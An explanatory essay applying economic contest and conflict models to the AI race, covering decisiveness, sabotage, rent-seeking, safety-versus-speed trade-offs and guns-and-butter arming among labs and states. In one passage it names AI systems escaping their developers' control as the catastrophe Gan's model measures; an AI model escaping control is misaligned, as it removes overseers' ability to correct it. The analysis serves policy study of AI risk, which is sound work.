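# Productive contest and appropriative conflict as models of the AI race

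## Building capability, taking it and denying it

The AI race is the competition among companies and among states to develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems and gain the profit, influence or security they bring. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for customers, researchers and computing power. The United States and China compete for economic and military advantage, partly through such companies and partly through their own rules and spending.

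A competitor in this race can spend on improving its own systems, on keeping a rival from improving theirs, or on taking what the rival has made. Economists model the first kind of spending separately from the other two. In a *productive contest*, the competitors mainly spend on their own capability, which has value whoever wins. In an *appropriative conflict*, they mainly spend on taking, denying or defending output instead of producing it. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Hirshleifer compared the choice to a footrace, which a runner can win by "running faster yourself, or tripping up your opponent". He added that production increases society's total wealth, while predation only redistributes it, minus whatever the struggle uses up.

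Advanced AI systems may cause serious harm through accident, misuse or behaviour their developers never intended, and reducing that danger takes money and time. How much rivals in a race put into this work depends on what they do with the rest of their budgets, so the two families of models can have different implications for safety.

### Contests and decisiveness

A *contest* is a competition in which each side spends resources it cannot recover to improve its chance of winning a prize. Elections, lawsuits, patent races and wars are all contests. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, stresses that winners as well as losers forfeit what they spend. For example, an AI developer cannot recover the electricity it used to train a model, whether it comes first or second.

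A *contest success function* is the formula that turns each side's spending into its chance of winning. The commonest is the ratio form. If two rivals spend G₁ and G₂, the first wins with probability

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

and the second with probability 1 − p₁. The exponent m is the contest's *decisiveness*: how strongly a given advantage in spending raises the chance of winning. Suppose one developer spends 60 and the other 40, in whatever unit. At m = 1 the first wins 60% of the time. At m = 2 the formula squares both amounts, giving 3,600 against 1,600, and the same lead wins about 69% of the time. At m = 0.5 it wins only 55%. As m grows without limit, the bigger spender becomes certain to win.

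Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe another way to read m. If each side's performance is its spending multiplied by a random factor, m is higher when that factor is less noisy. For AI, m would be high if capability were determined almost entirely by *compute* (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models), and low if it depended on which laboratory had the right idea first. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such functions from data, and the values of m given for the AI race are usually assumptions.

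Decisiveness (m) also affects how much the rivals spend. If the prize is worth V to each side, each raises its spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. For two equal rivals with m no greater than 1, each spends mV/4, a special case of a formula in Corchón's *The theory of contests*. With a prize of 100, each spends 12.5 at m = 0.5 and 25 at m = 1. Each still wins half the time, so the extra spending doesn't improve either side's chance of winning the prize.

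Strictly, V here is the *prize spread*, the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. In the model in *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a contestant's expected payoff is the loser's prize, plus the probability of winning times the spread, minus the cost of its effort. If the leading AI company earned 100 and the runner-up 80, V would be 20.

The ratio form is convenient, but it has an awkward property. A side that spends nothing loses for certain to a side that spends a cent. If neither spends anything, then, either can jump from a 50% chance to 100% at almost no cost, and Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed that peace can therefore never be an equilibrium under this formula. His alternative depends on the difference in spending:

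p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(G₂ − G₁)))

In the difference form, k sets how much a lead in spending improves the odds of winning, as m does in the ratio form. With k = 0.04, spending 60 against 40 wins 69% of the time, and so does spending 160 against 140. Under the ratio form with m = 1, spending 160 against 140 wins only 53% of the time. Under the difference form with the same k and a prize of 100, it is an equilibrium for both sides to spend nothing. A modeller's conclusion that two AI powers cannot both hold back may therefore result from the choice of formula.

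Two sides that spend the same amount can still have unequal chances of winning. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) multiplies one side's term in the ratio form by a weight ψ and the other's by 1 − ψ, to represent better technology or favourable geography. At m = 1, a side with a weight of 0.6 that spends 40 has the same chance of winning as a rival that spends 60. A laboratory with more efficient algorithms would have this kind of advantage.

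### Five uses of effort

So far the formula has had only one kind of spending in it. An AI budget has at least five.

*Building* is effort that improves one's own capability, such as research, data centres and training runs. *Taking* is gaining capability from what a rival has made, for example by stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. *Denying* is spending or rules meant to slow a rival. It can be legal, like export controls on chips, or illegal, like covert damage to a data centre. *Defending* is effort to protect one's own models and equipment from taking and denying.

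The older term for denial in contest theory is *sabotage*, which covers any costly act that lowers a rival's performance, whether or not it breaks a law. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of John H. Patterson of the National Cash Register Company, who in the 1890s employed salesmen with no duty to sell anything. They followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talked customers into cancelling their orders. According to Amegashie, theorists model sabotage in several ways: it may destroy the rival's output, raise the rival's cost of effort, or lower the value of the prize to the rival. A chip export control raises the rival's cost of effort, since the rival must pay more for the same compute. Closing a market to a rival's models would lower the value of the prize to that rival.

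The ratio form makes denial look attractive to whoever is ahead. At m = 1, a developer that leads by 60 to 40 can raise its chance of winning to 67% either by adding 20 to its own effort or by cutting its rival's by 10. If a unit of damage takes no more resources than a unit of building, the leader gains more by damaging its rival.

Chowdhury and Gürtler count the theft of information, as in the Watergate break-in, as sabotage. For AI, it is useful to distinguish theft from denial because the thief gains a working model. Unlike the owner of a stolen cow, the developer keeps the original, but loses part of its lead and perhaps some income.

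*Safety investment*, the fifth use, is money, staff, computing power or time spent on lowering the chance that AI causes serious harm. It competes with the other four uses for the same resources. Chips running safety tests cannot be used to train the next model, and a researcher studying how models deceive users could instead be making models faster or guarding them. A month of testing before release also gives a rival another month to catch up. Some safety work earns back its cost because customers want reliable systems, but much of it lowers risks that fall mainly on other people.

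The decisiveness of the contest affects how much moving resources into safety reduces a developer's chance of winning. If a developer spending 60 against a rival's 40 moves 10 of its 60 into safety, its chance of winning falls from 60% to 56% at m = 1. In the more decisive contest, at m = 2, it falls from 69% to 61%, a drop nearly twice as large.

### If the rival vanished

A rough test of whether spending is productive is whether it would still be worthwhile if the rival vanished. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) gives an example that illustrates this, though Tullock used it for another purpose. A firm that barely breaks even would earn $100 if all its competitors dropped out, so it will pay $99 to force them out. If they had already closed for their own reasons, spending the $99 would gain the firm nothing.

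A training run mostly passes the test, because the finished model could still write code and answer questions for paying customers if there were no competitor. But rivalry may have made the run bigger or earlier, and any money the developer spent only to release in March instead of June fails. So the test works better when applied to each additional dollar of spending than to a whole project.

A rule against exporting chips to a rival country can be useful only if there is a rival to slow down. Without one, the rule would only reduce sales for the government's own chip makers. The same would be true of a secret operation against a rival's data centre, which would also have no purpose without the rival.

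Distillation from a rival's model also fails, for a different reason. If everyone did it, there would be nothing left to copy. That verdict is a little harsh, because the copier ends up with a working model that people can use, which puts distillation closer to production than most kinds of taking. A company that distils its own large model into a smaller, cheaper one is only building capability.

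A good part of the spending on guarding a model against theft would still be worthwhile if the rival disappeared, because criminals and other states would also want the weights and could do harm with them. Some of that spending therefore doubles as safety investment. Security would become unnecessary without the rival only if the rival were the sole threat.

Buying scarce chips builds a developer's own capability and also denies chips to its rivals. A developer might buy 100,000 chips when it would have bought only 70,000 at the same price without a rival. The 70,000 are for building, and the other 30,000 are for outpacing the rival or keeping chips from it. The comparison holds the price fixed because chips would be cheaper without the rival, and the developer might then buy more. In a shortage, even the first 70,000 leave the rival with fewer chips, and an outsider who sees only the order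 cannot tell how much of it the buyer meant as denial.

Safety investment would clearly still be worthwhile without a competitor, because a catastrophe would be just as bad and there would be more time to prevent it.

Spending that a developer would not make without a rival can still benefit others. Skaperdas and Vaidya define conflict as an interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs that work against one another, and they call it *pure conflict* only when third parties gain nothing. Sport is conflict but not pure conflict, because a footballer's training would be pointless without an opponent, yet the crowd enjoys the match. A model released three months early because of a race is somewhat similar. The developer would not have hurried without a rival, but users gain from the earlier release, provided the model is safe.

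### Where the ideas came from

Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people direct their efforts either to producing goods or to appropriating goods that others have produced. Economists did little with this idea for half a century, until Trygve Haavelmo, better known for basing economic statistics on probability theory, took it up in his 1954 book *A Study in the Theory of Economic Evolution*. Haavelmo wanted to explain why some regions starve while others prosper. According to the University of Oslo, he looked for a model in which all countries behave in roughly the same way and still end up unequal. Garfinkel and Skaperdas believe he was the first economist to model the choice between production and appropriation, but they report that this part of his work had no discernible influence.

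From the 1950s, economists measured the harm that monopolies do and found it surprisingly small. Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that they had left out what firms spend on getting and keeping a monopoly. He compared this to theft, where the thief invests in stealing and the victim in locks. Anne Krueger arrived at much the same theory in 1974 and introduced the term *rent-seeking*, still used for spending to obtain special privileges, typically from a government. The ratio form with its exponent comes from a paper Tullock published in 1980.

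Tullock's contestants fight over a prize of fixed size. From the late 1980s, Hirshleifer, Herschel Grossman and others put the formula into models where contestants also decide how much to produce. The best known of these is the guns-and-butter model. Models of sabotage came from the economics of pay and promotion. Ronald Dye in 1984 and Edward Lazear in 1989 were the first to let contestants damage one another's work, and Lazear studied how this affects the best gap between a winner's pay and a loser's.

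Because of these origins, the theories make different assumptions about ordinary effort. Lazear's workers make something useful while they compete, whereas Tullock's lobbyists do not. Amegashie notes that sabotage by these lobbyists is no more wasteful than their ordinary effort. Anyone who builds a model from both traditions has to specify which kind of effort goes into AI.

### Prizes that exist and prizes that rivals make

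Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, distinguishes the two traditions by where the prize comes from and what fighting costs. In a rent-seeking model, the prize is fixed and external, arriving "like manna from heaven", and each contestant pays for its effort out of pocket. In a production-and-conflict model, each contestant divides a limited resource between producing and fighting. The prize is everything the contestants jointly produce, and the cost of fighting is the production they give up.

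S is the fixed prize, R is each contestant's resource, and F is its fighting effort. All unit costs equal 1. A rent-seeker's payoff is its share of S, minus F. A producer's payoff is its share of the sum of everyone's R − F. The ratio form sets the share in both cases. With m, R and S all equal to 1, Hausken's solutions are as follows.

| | Two rivals | Three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Production and conflict: each one's fighting | 1/2 | 2/3 |
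| Production and conflict: each one's payoff | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Rent-seeking: each one's fighting | 1/4 | 2/9 |
| Rent-seeking: each one's payoff | 1/4 | 1/9 |

Setting R and S to the same number is arbitrary, so only the change from one column to the next means much. Adding a third rival reduces each producer's payoff by a third and each rent-seeker's by more than half. Hausken's explanation is that a newcomer to the production model brings a resource that increases total output, while a newcomer to the rent-seeking model only seeks a share of the prize. In his own solution, however, total output grows only when m is below 1. At m = 1 it is 1 with either two or three rivals, because the extra fighting uses up everything the newcomer adds, and when m is above 1 it shrinks. A new AI laboratory in a conflict over output would therefore add to the world's useful capability only if the conflict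 were not too decisive.

In Hausken's model, rent-seekers can end up with a negative payoff when decisiveness is high, but producers never do. Producers still fight hard, though. An earlier paper, *A comparison of rent-seeking models and economic models of conflict* (1997), found that where the two kinds of model can be compared, the conflict model tends to involve relatively more spending on redistributing wealth.

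Hausken also modeled groups whose members fight each other while jointly fighting another group. AI has something like this structure, since companies compete within countries and countries compete with each other. In the rent-seeking model, where the prize is fixed, members leave the outside fight to their colleagues. With two groups of ten and m = 1, fighting within groups exceeds fighting between them by 180 to 1. In the production model, where the prize is what the groups produce, the two are almost equal, because the other group has goods worth seizing and one's own goods need protection. Adding a second group to a single large one therefore cuts payoffs to about a quarter in the production model, compared with about half in the rent-seeking model. If this carries over to AI, rivalry between states does much more harm once each has models worth stealing.

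Part of the prize in AI exists from the start, and part is created by the contestants' efforts. In the simplest case, Corchón writes the prize's value as V₀ + a(G₁ + G₂), where V₀ is the value there from the start, G₁ and G₂ are the two contestants' efforts, and a measures how much those efforts add. If a is zero, the contest is rent-seeking. He remarks that a planner who cared about welfare would stop many such contests, but might subsidise one that produces something useful, such as research. The value of a is probably large for two companies selling software to the same customers, but for two states that each want to be first to a military advantage, most of the prize's value may lie in V₀.

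## The AI race as a contest to build first

In the simplest model of the AI race, the prize is fixed and the only way to win it is to build. Suppose n developers compete for a prize worth V. Garfinkel and Skaperdas extend the ratio form to any number of rivals by adding each one's spending, raised to the power m, to the bottom of the fraction. When all n spend the same amount G, one more dollar raises a developer's chance by m(n − 1)/(n²G). Each developer stops where that gain, multiplied by V, is worth exactly the dollar it costs, which gives

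G = m(n − 1)V / n²

For two rivals, this equals the mV/4 from the previous section. The results below are for a prize of 100 and m = 1.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each one's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 11 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |

Each developer spends less as more developers compete, but their total spending rises towards the full value of the prize. Fifty developers would spend 98 in total.

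Two rivals who agreed to spend nothing and split the prize would have 50 each instead of 25. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that this gain equals what each side would otherwise have spent on the contest. The contestants in their model can't get it because there is no higher authority to enforce the agreement. States also lack such an authority, but companies in the same country have a government that could hold them to a common rule.

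### What the spending buys

Economists count everything that competing lobbyists spend as waste. But when five AI laboratories together spend 80 to win a prize worth 100, the spending also produces working models, data centres and trained researchers, and customers can use the runner-up's model as well as the winner's. Some of the 80 is still wasted, because the laboratories each solve many of the same engineering problems and part of the money only brings a release forward by a few weeks. Even so, high total spending is not in itself a reason to want less racing, although it would be a reason to want less lobbying.

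The larger social loss is probably the reduction in safety investment caused by racing, which the formula omits. To show how much developers would still invest in safety during a race, the model has to include that investment as a second choice for each developer.

### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice*, a short technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), added that choice. A journal published the report in 2016, and later models build on it. Each team in its model has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit, so the team performs at x − s. The team with the highest performance always wins. Its system then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everybody with probability 1 − s.

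How hard the teams race depends on their *enmity*, e. At e = 0, a team values its rival's success as much as its own, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capability, the leader's investment in safety equals its lead divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader invests 0.3, the follower invests nothing, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader invested any more, the follower would overtake it. At e = 0.5, the follower has something to lose from a disaster even if it comes second, so it also invests 0.3. That lets the leader invest 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the teams are exactly level, neither invests anything and disaster is certain.

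*Racing to the Precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity can both raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it finds that information raises the danger too. Teams cut safety to almost nothing when they know they are neck and neck, and they have less reason to do so when they know less about one another.

These conclusions rest on two strong assumptions. One is that the slightest advantage in performance guarantees victory, which amounts to infinite decisiveness. The other is that only the winner's system can do harm.

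### Luck and the loser's safety

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the first assumption. In its model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system, and the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. The paper uses the difference form of the contest success function, so its values of m can't be compared with the ratio-form values above.

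The case of two evenly matched states that know they are level is easy to work out. If one of them shaves a little off its safety, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times the amount it shaved. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, because a rival's success has some value too unless enmity is total. The price is that in the half of cases where it wins, its technology is that much less safe. Gain and price balance at

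s = 2 / (em)

With full enmity, both states choose complete safety at m = 2, half that level at m = 4 and a fifth of it at m = 10. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 50% and then to 80%. When luck largely decides the race, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so the states don't do it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are also usually more dangerous in the general case. A race to train ever larger models with known methods would therefore be more dangerous than one that depends on an unpredictable discovery.

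The effect of sharing information also depends on how decisive the race is. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and give up safety to win. The loss of safety outweighs the reduced competition only when the race is highly decisive. An earlier draft of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), simulates a race with an enmity of 0.9. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous when the decisiveness parameter m is above about 6, and private knowledge is more dangerous over a range below that. The atomic bomb illustrates the danger of not knowing a rival's capabilities. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

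The assumption about the winner matters at least as much for AI. A company that comes second still has a powerful model that can do harm. The 2022 draft therefore makes overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and losers' safety. If capability rises gradually, so that the losers also have strong systems at the end, the draft puts the winner's weight close to 1/n in a race with n competitors, or one half in a two-way race.

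Giving the loser's safety more weight makes the race more dangerous. With full enmity and m = 4, the evenly matched states each choose a safety level of 0.5 when only the winner's safety counts. When both count equally, each chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Each state's investment in safety then has only half the effect, and each can rely on the other's efforts, so both invest less, as countries do when they rely on others to cut carbon emissions.

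*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* adds a further reason when the rivals are not equally capable. Losers tend to be the less capable developers, who skimp on safety more in the hope of catching up. In the model, the result reverses if the rivals know each other's capabilities and the loser already counts for more than the winner. Shifting still more weight to the loser then lowers the risk. The three researchers consider that case unrealistic, since a developer that fails to build the technology is unlikely to be the greater danger.

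Full enmity describes two hostile states better than two companies. A company's owners and staff would also be safe if a competitor built a safe system first, so they have more reason to care that the winner's system is safe. But the loser's weight is probably high for companies, because they often sell comparable models at the same time.

### More firms, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026) is mainly about market structure. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first, while safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it causes a catastrophe.

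If the same pool of resources is divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction of its share into speed and a smaller fraction into safety. The industry as a whole gets faster and less safe, although it has no more money or chips than before. In the fixed-prize formula, total spending on the contest also rises with the number of contestants, from 50 with two to 80 with five, but the extra spending comes out of their profits rather than out of safety.

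When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. As an invented example, suppose the winner earns 100 and a catastrophe costs every firm 100, whether or not it took part. With two firms and a 20% chance of catastrophe, each can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100, or 20. With five firms the chance of catastrophe is 30%, and each can expect 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100, or −16. All five would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out leaves four others racing. If their chance of catastrophe is 28%, the firm that left can expect −28, which is worse than the −16 it could expect by staying in.

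Dziuda says in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", since a catastrophe would hit them anyway. This would explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. It would also explain why they might sincerely ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up.

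*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the timing of deployment and reaches a similar result. Rivals deploy too early, even though the expected value is negative, because waiting would not protect them from a catastrophe caused by someone else. The paper cites AI laboratories that closed their safety teams as evidence that this is already happening. This evidence is weak, since a company can close a team for other reasons or move its work elsewhere.

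The critical number of firms also determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. More money or compute per firm always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the extra resources make a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives, because firms put enough of them into safety. When there are more firms than that, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A limit on compute could therefore backfire if it applied to two or three firms that had good reason to protect a valuable prize.

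### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to work out how much faster rival laboratories develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Three identical laboratories each choose what share of their compute to put into capability research. Safety gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. Progress accelerates because compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. With half of their compute in research, the laboratories finish in 18 months and make half of the total progress in the last three. Halving the research share to 25% delays the finish only to about 22 months, because compute keeps growing.

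The model represents danger as a *hazard*, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not happened yet. Part of the danger comes from having a powerful AI model in use and builds up month by month. Another part comes from training a stronger AI model whose properties nobody yet knows, and builds up with each advance. Safety research reduces both. A year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to grow but adds months of exposure to the AI models in use.

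A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories wipes them all out. If they survive, each keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a commercial prize worth 3B. A laboratory's chance of winning this prize depends on how far ahead of the others it arrives, again through the difference form. A laboratory that arrives a year before two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

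The outcome then depends on how large a cut in *cumulative hazard* (the monthly rates added up over the whole period) a laboratory demands before it will accept another month of delay. Gan calls this required cut the hurdle. Under a common rule that maximises the three laboratories' joint value, the only loss from delay is interest of 0.25% a month, because somebody wins the prize whatever the pace.

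A laboratory choosing alone has two further reasons to hurry. One is the *hazard externality*. Its speed endangers three businesses, but it counts only the loss of its own, a third of the damage. It therefore demands a cut three times as large, 0.75%, before it will wait. The other is the contest. Arriving a month earlier takes some chance of the prize away from the others, which is worth 2.5% to the laboratory. That gain is also weighed against only a third of the damage, so it adds three times as much, 7.5%, to the hurdle. In symbols, with N laboratories, a monthly interest rate r, contest sensitivity κ and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, the hurdle is

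Nr + κ(N − 1)π

or about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under the common rule. (κ measures decisiveness per month of head start.) The table gives the consequences, including what happens when Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality alone.

| | Compute in research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
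| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months come from putting 3.1% into the model's formula for the arrival date.

Racing adds 69 percentage points to the risk, and the share due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which eliminates 91% of the added risk. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the added risk. The average over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the damage triples the weight of every private reason for speed, including the prize.

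The contest also matters less when the danger is smaller. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second. The average is 44%, which makes the hazard externality the larger cause on average. This affects which remedy would do more, because making laboratories pay for the harm they cause would reduce the hazard externality, while a smaller prize spread or a less decisive race would weaken the contest.

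The pace is very sensitive to decisiveness, κ. Halving κ cuts research's share of compute from 50% to 8% and the risk from 75% to 49%. Doubling it raises research's share to the 95% ceiling and the risk to 81%.

Adding laboratories has a similar effect in the main version of the model. Two laboratories put 11% of compute into research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five reach the ceiling. Each newcomer brings its own compute, unlike the firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which divide a fixed pool. The main version holds the industry's total hazard at a given pace constant, regardless of the number of laboratories. If each newcomer also brings its own hazard, each laboratory may do less research as the field grows, but the total risk still rises from one laboratory to five in every case.

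### One laboratory slows down

If only one of the three laboratories adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral restraint. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the model with three laboratories, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times a laboratory's ordinary business, and by speeding up if it is worth less. In Gan's main case the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a small act of restraint has no effect on the others. Restraint by one company may be worth trying, but neither model gives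 reason to think it can replace a rule that applies to every company.

More safety work without a limit on speed also reduces risk less than it might seem to. When every laboratory must put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, the laboratories raise research to 75% and take the difference from customers. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, whereas it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited speed. The White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement among AI and chip companies on safety controls and audits, likewise does not limit speed.

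### If every laboratory published at once

Like a common rule, an ideal form of open source ends the race in this model. Gan considers the case in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings as soon as it has them, so all three work from one shared frontier.

When the laboratories share a frontier, the contest disappears because none of them can get ahead of the others. The hazard externality disappears too. A laboratory with its own frontier gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the damage. With a shared frontier, its research is a third of the total, so an extra hour of research brings the common arrival date forward by only a third as much, and the laboratory gets a third of the benefit while still counting a third of the damage. That is the same balance as for the industry as a whole, so the laboratories choose the pace of the common rule and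 put an average of 0.06% of compute into research instead of 50%.

This result differs from that of *Racing to the Precipice*, where openness makes things worse, because the two models are about different kinds of openness. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team learns how close its rival is, which gives it a reason to cut corners, but it still has only its own technology. Here, a team receives its rival's findings, so neither team can gain or lose a lead.

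Actual releases fall well short of the ideal. A laboratory that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, which brings back part of the contest. Any research it keeps private again helps it get ahead, so it has a strong motive to hold back the most useful findings. Publication also reaches foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. The hazard in the model is AI systems escaping their developers' control, so the result does not count the harm that criminals or hostile states could do with published methods. The finding is better read as an explanation of why secrecy and speed go together than as a case for releasing everything.

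### Where the numbers come from

Gan's calculation takes the 18 months as an input. That figure, the three companies and the 75% chance of catastrophe all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example also includes a judgement that outside assessors and government caps on risk would together lower that chance to 40%. The model uses this figure to set how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

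Other inputs are assumptions, including the size of the prize, the interest rate, the growth of compute, the 5% that goes to safety and the 50% that racing laboratories put into research. Gan fits κ so that the laboratories choose that 50%. The model can therefore show how strong the contest would have to be if AI companies race at that speed, and how much slower they would go without the contest, but it can't show that they race.

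Some conclusions hold when these inputs change. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the common rule still stretches it to 84 months and cuts the risk from 75% to 4%. But the calibration fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because no value of κ then leads laboratories to choose 50% research. In the low-risk case, they would go faster than that even without a prize to compete for, since waiting adds so little safety. Surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, below the 12% limit, but these estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so Gan has some reason to use a higher figure.

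The value of delay depends mainly on safety research making progress in the meantime. Without that progress, slowing down would only add months of exposure, so no racing laboratory would choose it and no common rule would require it. Anyone who doubts that a few extra years would make AI much safer has reason to give the 69-month figure little weight.

The common rule also puts 0.06% of compute into research, which is close to a halt and more extreme than anything a government is likely to adopt. It looks attractive in the model partly because the laboratories' payoff excludes what they earn or lose from customers in the meantime, and what the public loses by waiting for better medicines or cheaper services. The payoff also excludes the losses a catastrophe would cause outside the industry, and counting those would make the rule look better. If the rule may delay the end of takeoff by no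 more than 12 months, the best outcome is a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of catastrophe. That is still a large improvement on 75%, and a more useful figure for policy.

Each laboratory also picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so it cannot respond when a rival pulls ahead, whereas the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can change speed or pause at any moment. The prize in Gan's model is commercial leadership among companies in a single country, where one government could limit them all. Two rival states would need to agree on a limit themselves and check that the other complied.

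## The AI race as a conflict over output

Two states competing in AI have no government above them to protect what each one builds. Either may try to steal the other's models, cut off its chips or damage its data centres, and each must guard against the same. Garfinkel and Skaperdas analyse rivals in this position with the *guns-and-butter model*, in which each side divides its resources between production (butter) and arms (guns), and the arms determine who gets the joint output. In the AI race, arms would include efforts to steal, deny and defend models, chips and data centres, as well as ordinary weapons.

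Suppose each side has resources R and puts G of them into arms. Each side then produces R − G, so their joint output is 2(R − G). A side's expected payoff is this joint output multiplied by its chance of winning, which is given by the ratio form. If both sides are risk-neutral, it makes no difference whether the winner takes everything or the two sides divide the output in proportion to their chances of winning.

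Each side arms until one more unit of arms gains it no more than it costs. When the two are level, an extra unit raises a side's chance of winning by m/(4G), and the joint output at stake is 2(R − G). The cost is one unit of lost output. But the side could expect to receive only half of that unit, so it counts the cost as 1/2. Gain and cost are equal when m(R − G) = G, which gives

G = mR / (m + 1)

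The table shows the results when each side has resources of 100.

| Decisiveness (m) | Share spent on arms | Each side's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | one third | 67 |
| 1 | one half | 50 |
| 2 | two thirds | 33 |

Without arms, each side would have 100. With them, each still wins half the time.

Each side arms heavily here because half of the output it gives up by arming would have gone to its rival anyway. At m = 1, each side devotes 50 to arms in a fight over a joint output of 100, twice as much as each would if the prize were fixed at 100.

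The share spent on arms also doesn't depend on R, so greater wealth alone would not make the two sides less inclined to fight over it. If AI doubled the resources of both sides, they would be twice as well off and would spend twice as much on arms.

### The paradox of power

If one side instead has 120 and the other 80, both still spend 50 on arms at m = 1, which is 42% of the richer side's resources and 63% of the poorer side's. The richer side then produces 70 and the poorer side 30, but each can expect half of the total, or 50. Hirshleifer called this the *paradox of power*.

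Both sides stop at the same amount of arms, whatever they started with, because each gives up one unit of output for an extra unit of arms, which improves its claim to the same joint pool. If this carried over to AI, a state with two thirds of its rival's compute could match it in espionage and cyber-attack, but would then build much less.

The result fails when the gap is too wide. At m = 1 the poorer side needs more than a third of the richer side's resources, and at m = 2 more than half, or it runs out of resources before it can match its rival's arming. With 180 against 20 and m = 1, the poorer side spends all 20 on arms. The richer side spends about 43 and wins 68% of the time, well below its 90% share of the resources. Total arming falls from 100 to 63, so less is wasted than in a close rivalry.

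Garfinkel and Skaperdas give two other conditions under which the richer side arms more and is more likely to win. One is that the sides dislike risk. The other is that their contributions complement each other, as they would if one country made advanced chips and the other refined the minerals that go into them.

### More productive and less likely to win

A difference in productivity can leave the more productive side with less than its rival. In one example, both sides have resources of 120, but one turns each unit into four units of output and the other into only one. At m = 1, the more productive side spends 50 on arms and produces 280, while its rival spends 100 and produces 20, for a total output of 300. The more productive side wins only a third of the time, so its expected share is 100 and its rival's is 200.

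The more productive side gives up four units of output for each unit of arms, while its rival gives up one. Each side does more of what it is relatively good at, which for the less productive side is fighting, so that side arms more. In general, the ratio of the less productive side's arms to the more productive side's is the inverse ratio of their productivities, raised to the power 1/(m + 1). When m = 1, this is the square root of four, so the less productive side has twice as many arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas see the same pattern in much of human history, when kings and knights owed their standard of living to force rather than production.

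This result also has limits. With equal resources, the less productive side spends everything it has on arms once its rival is about 5.8 times as productive. Any further advantage in productivity leaves the odds at 29 to 71.

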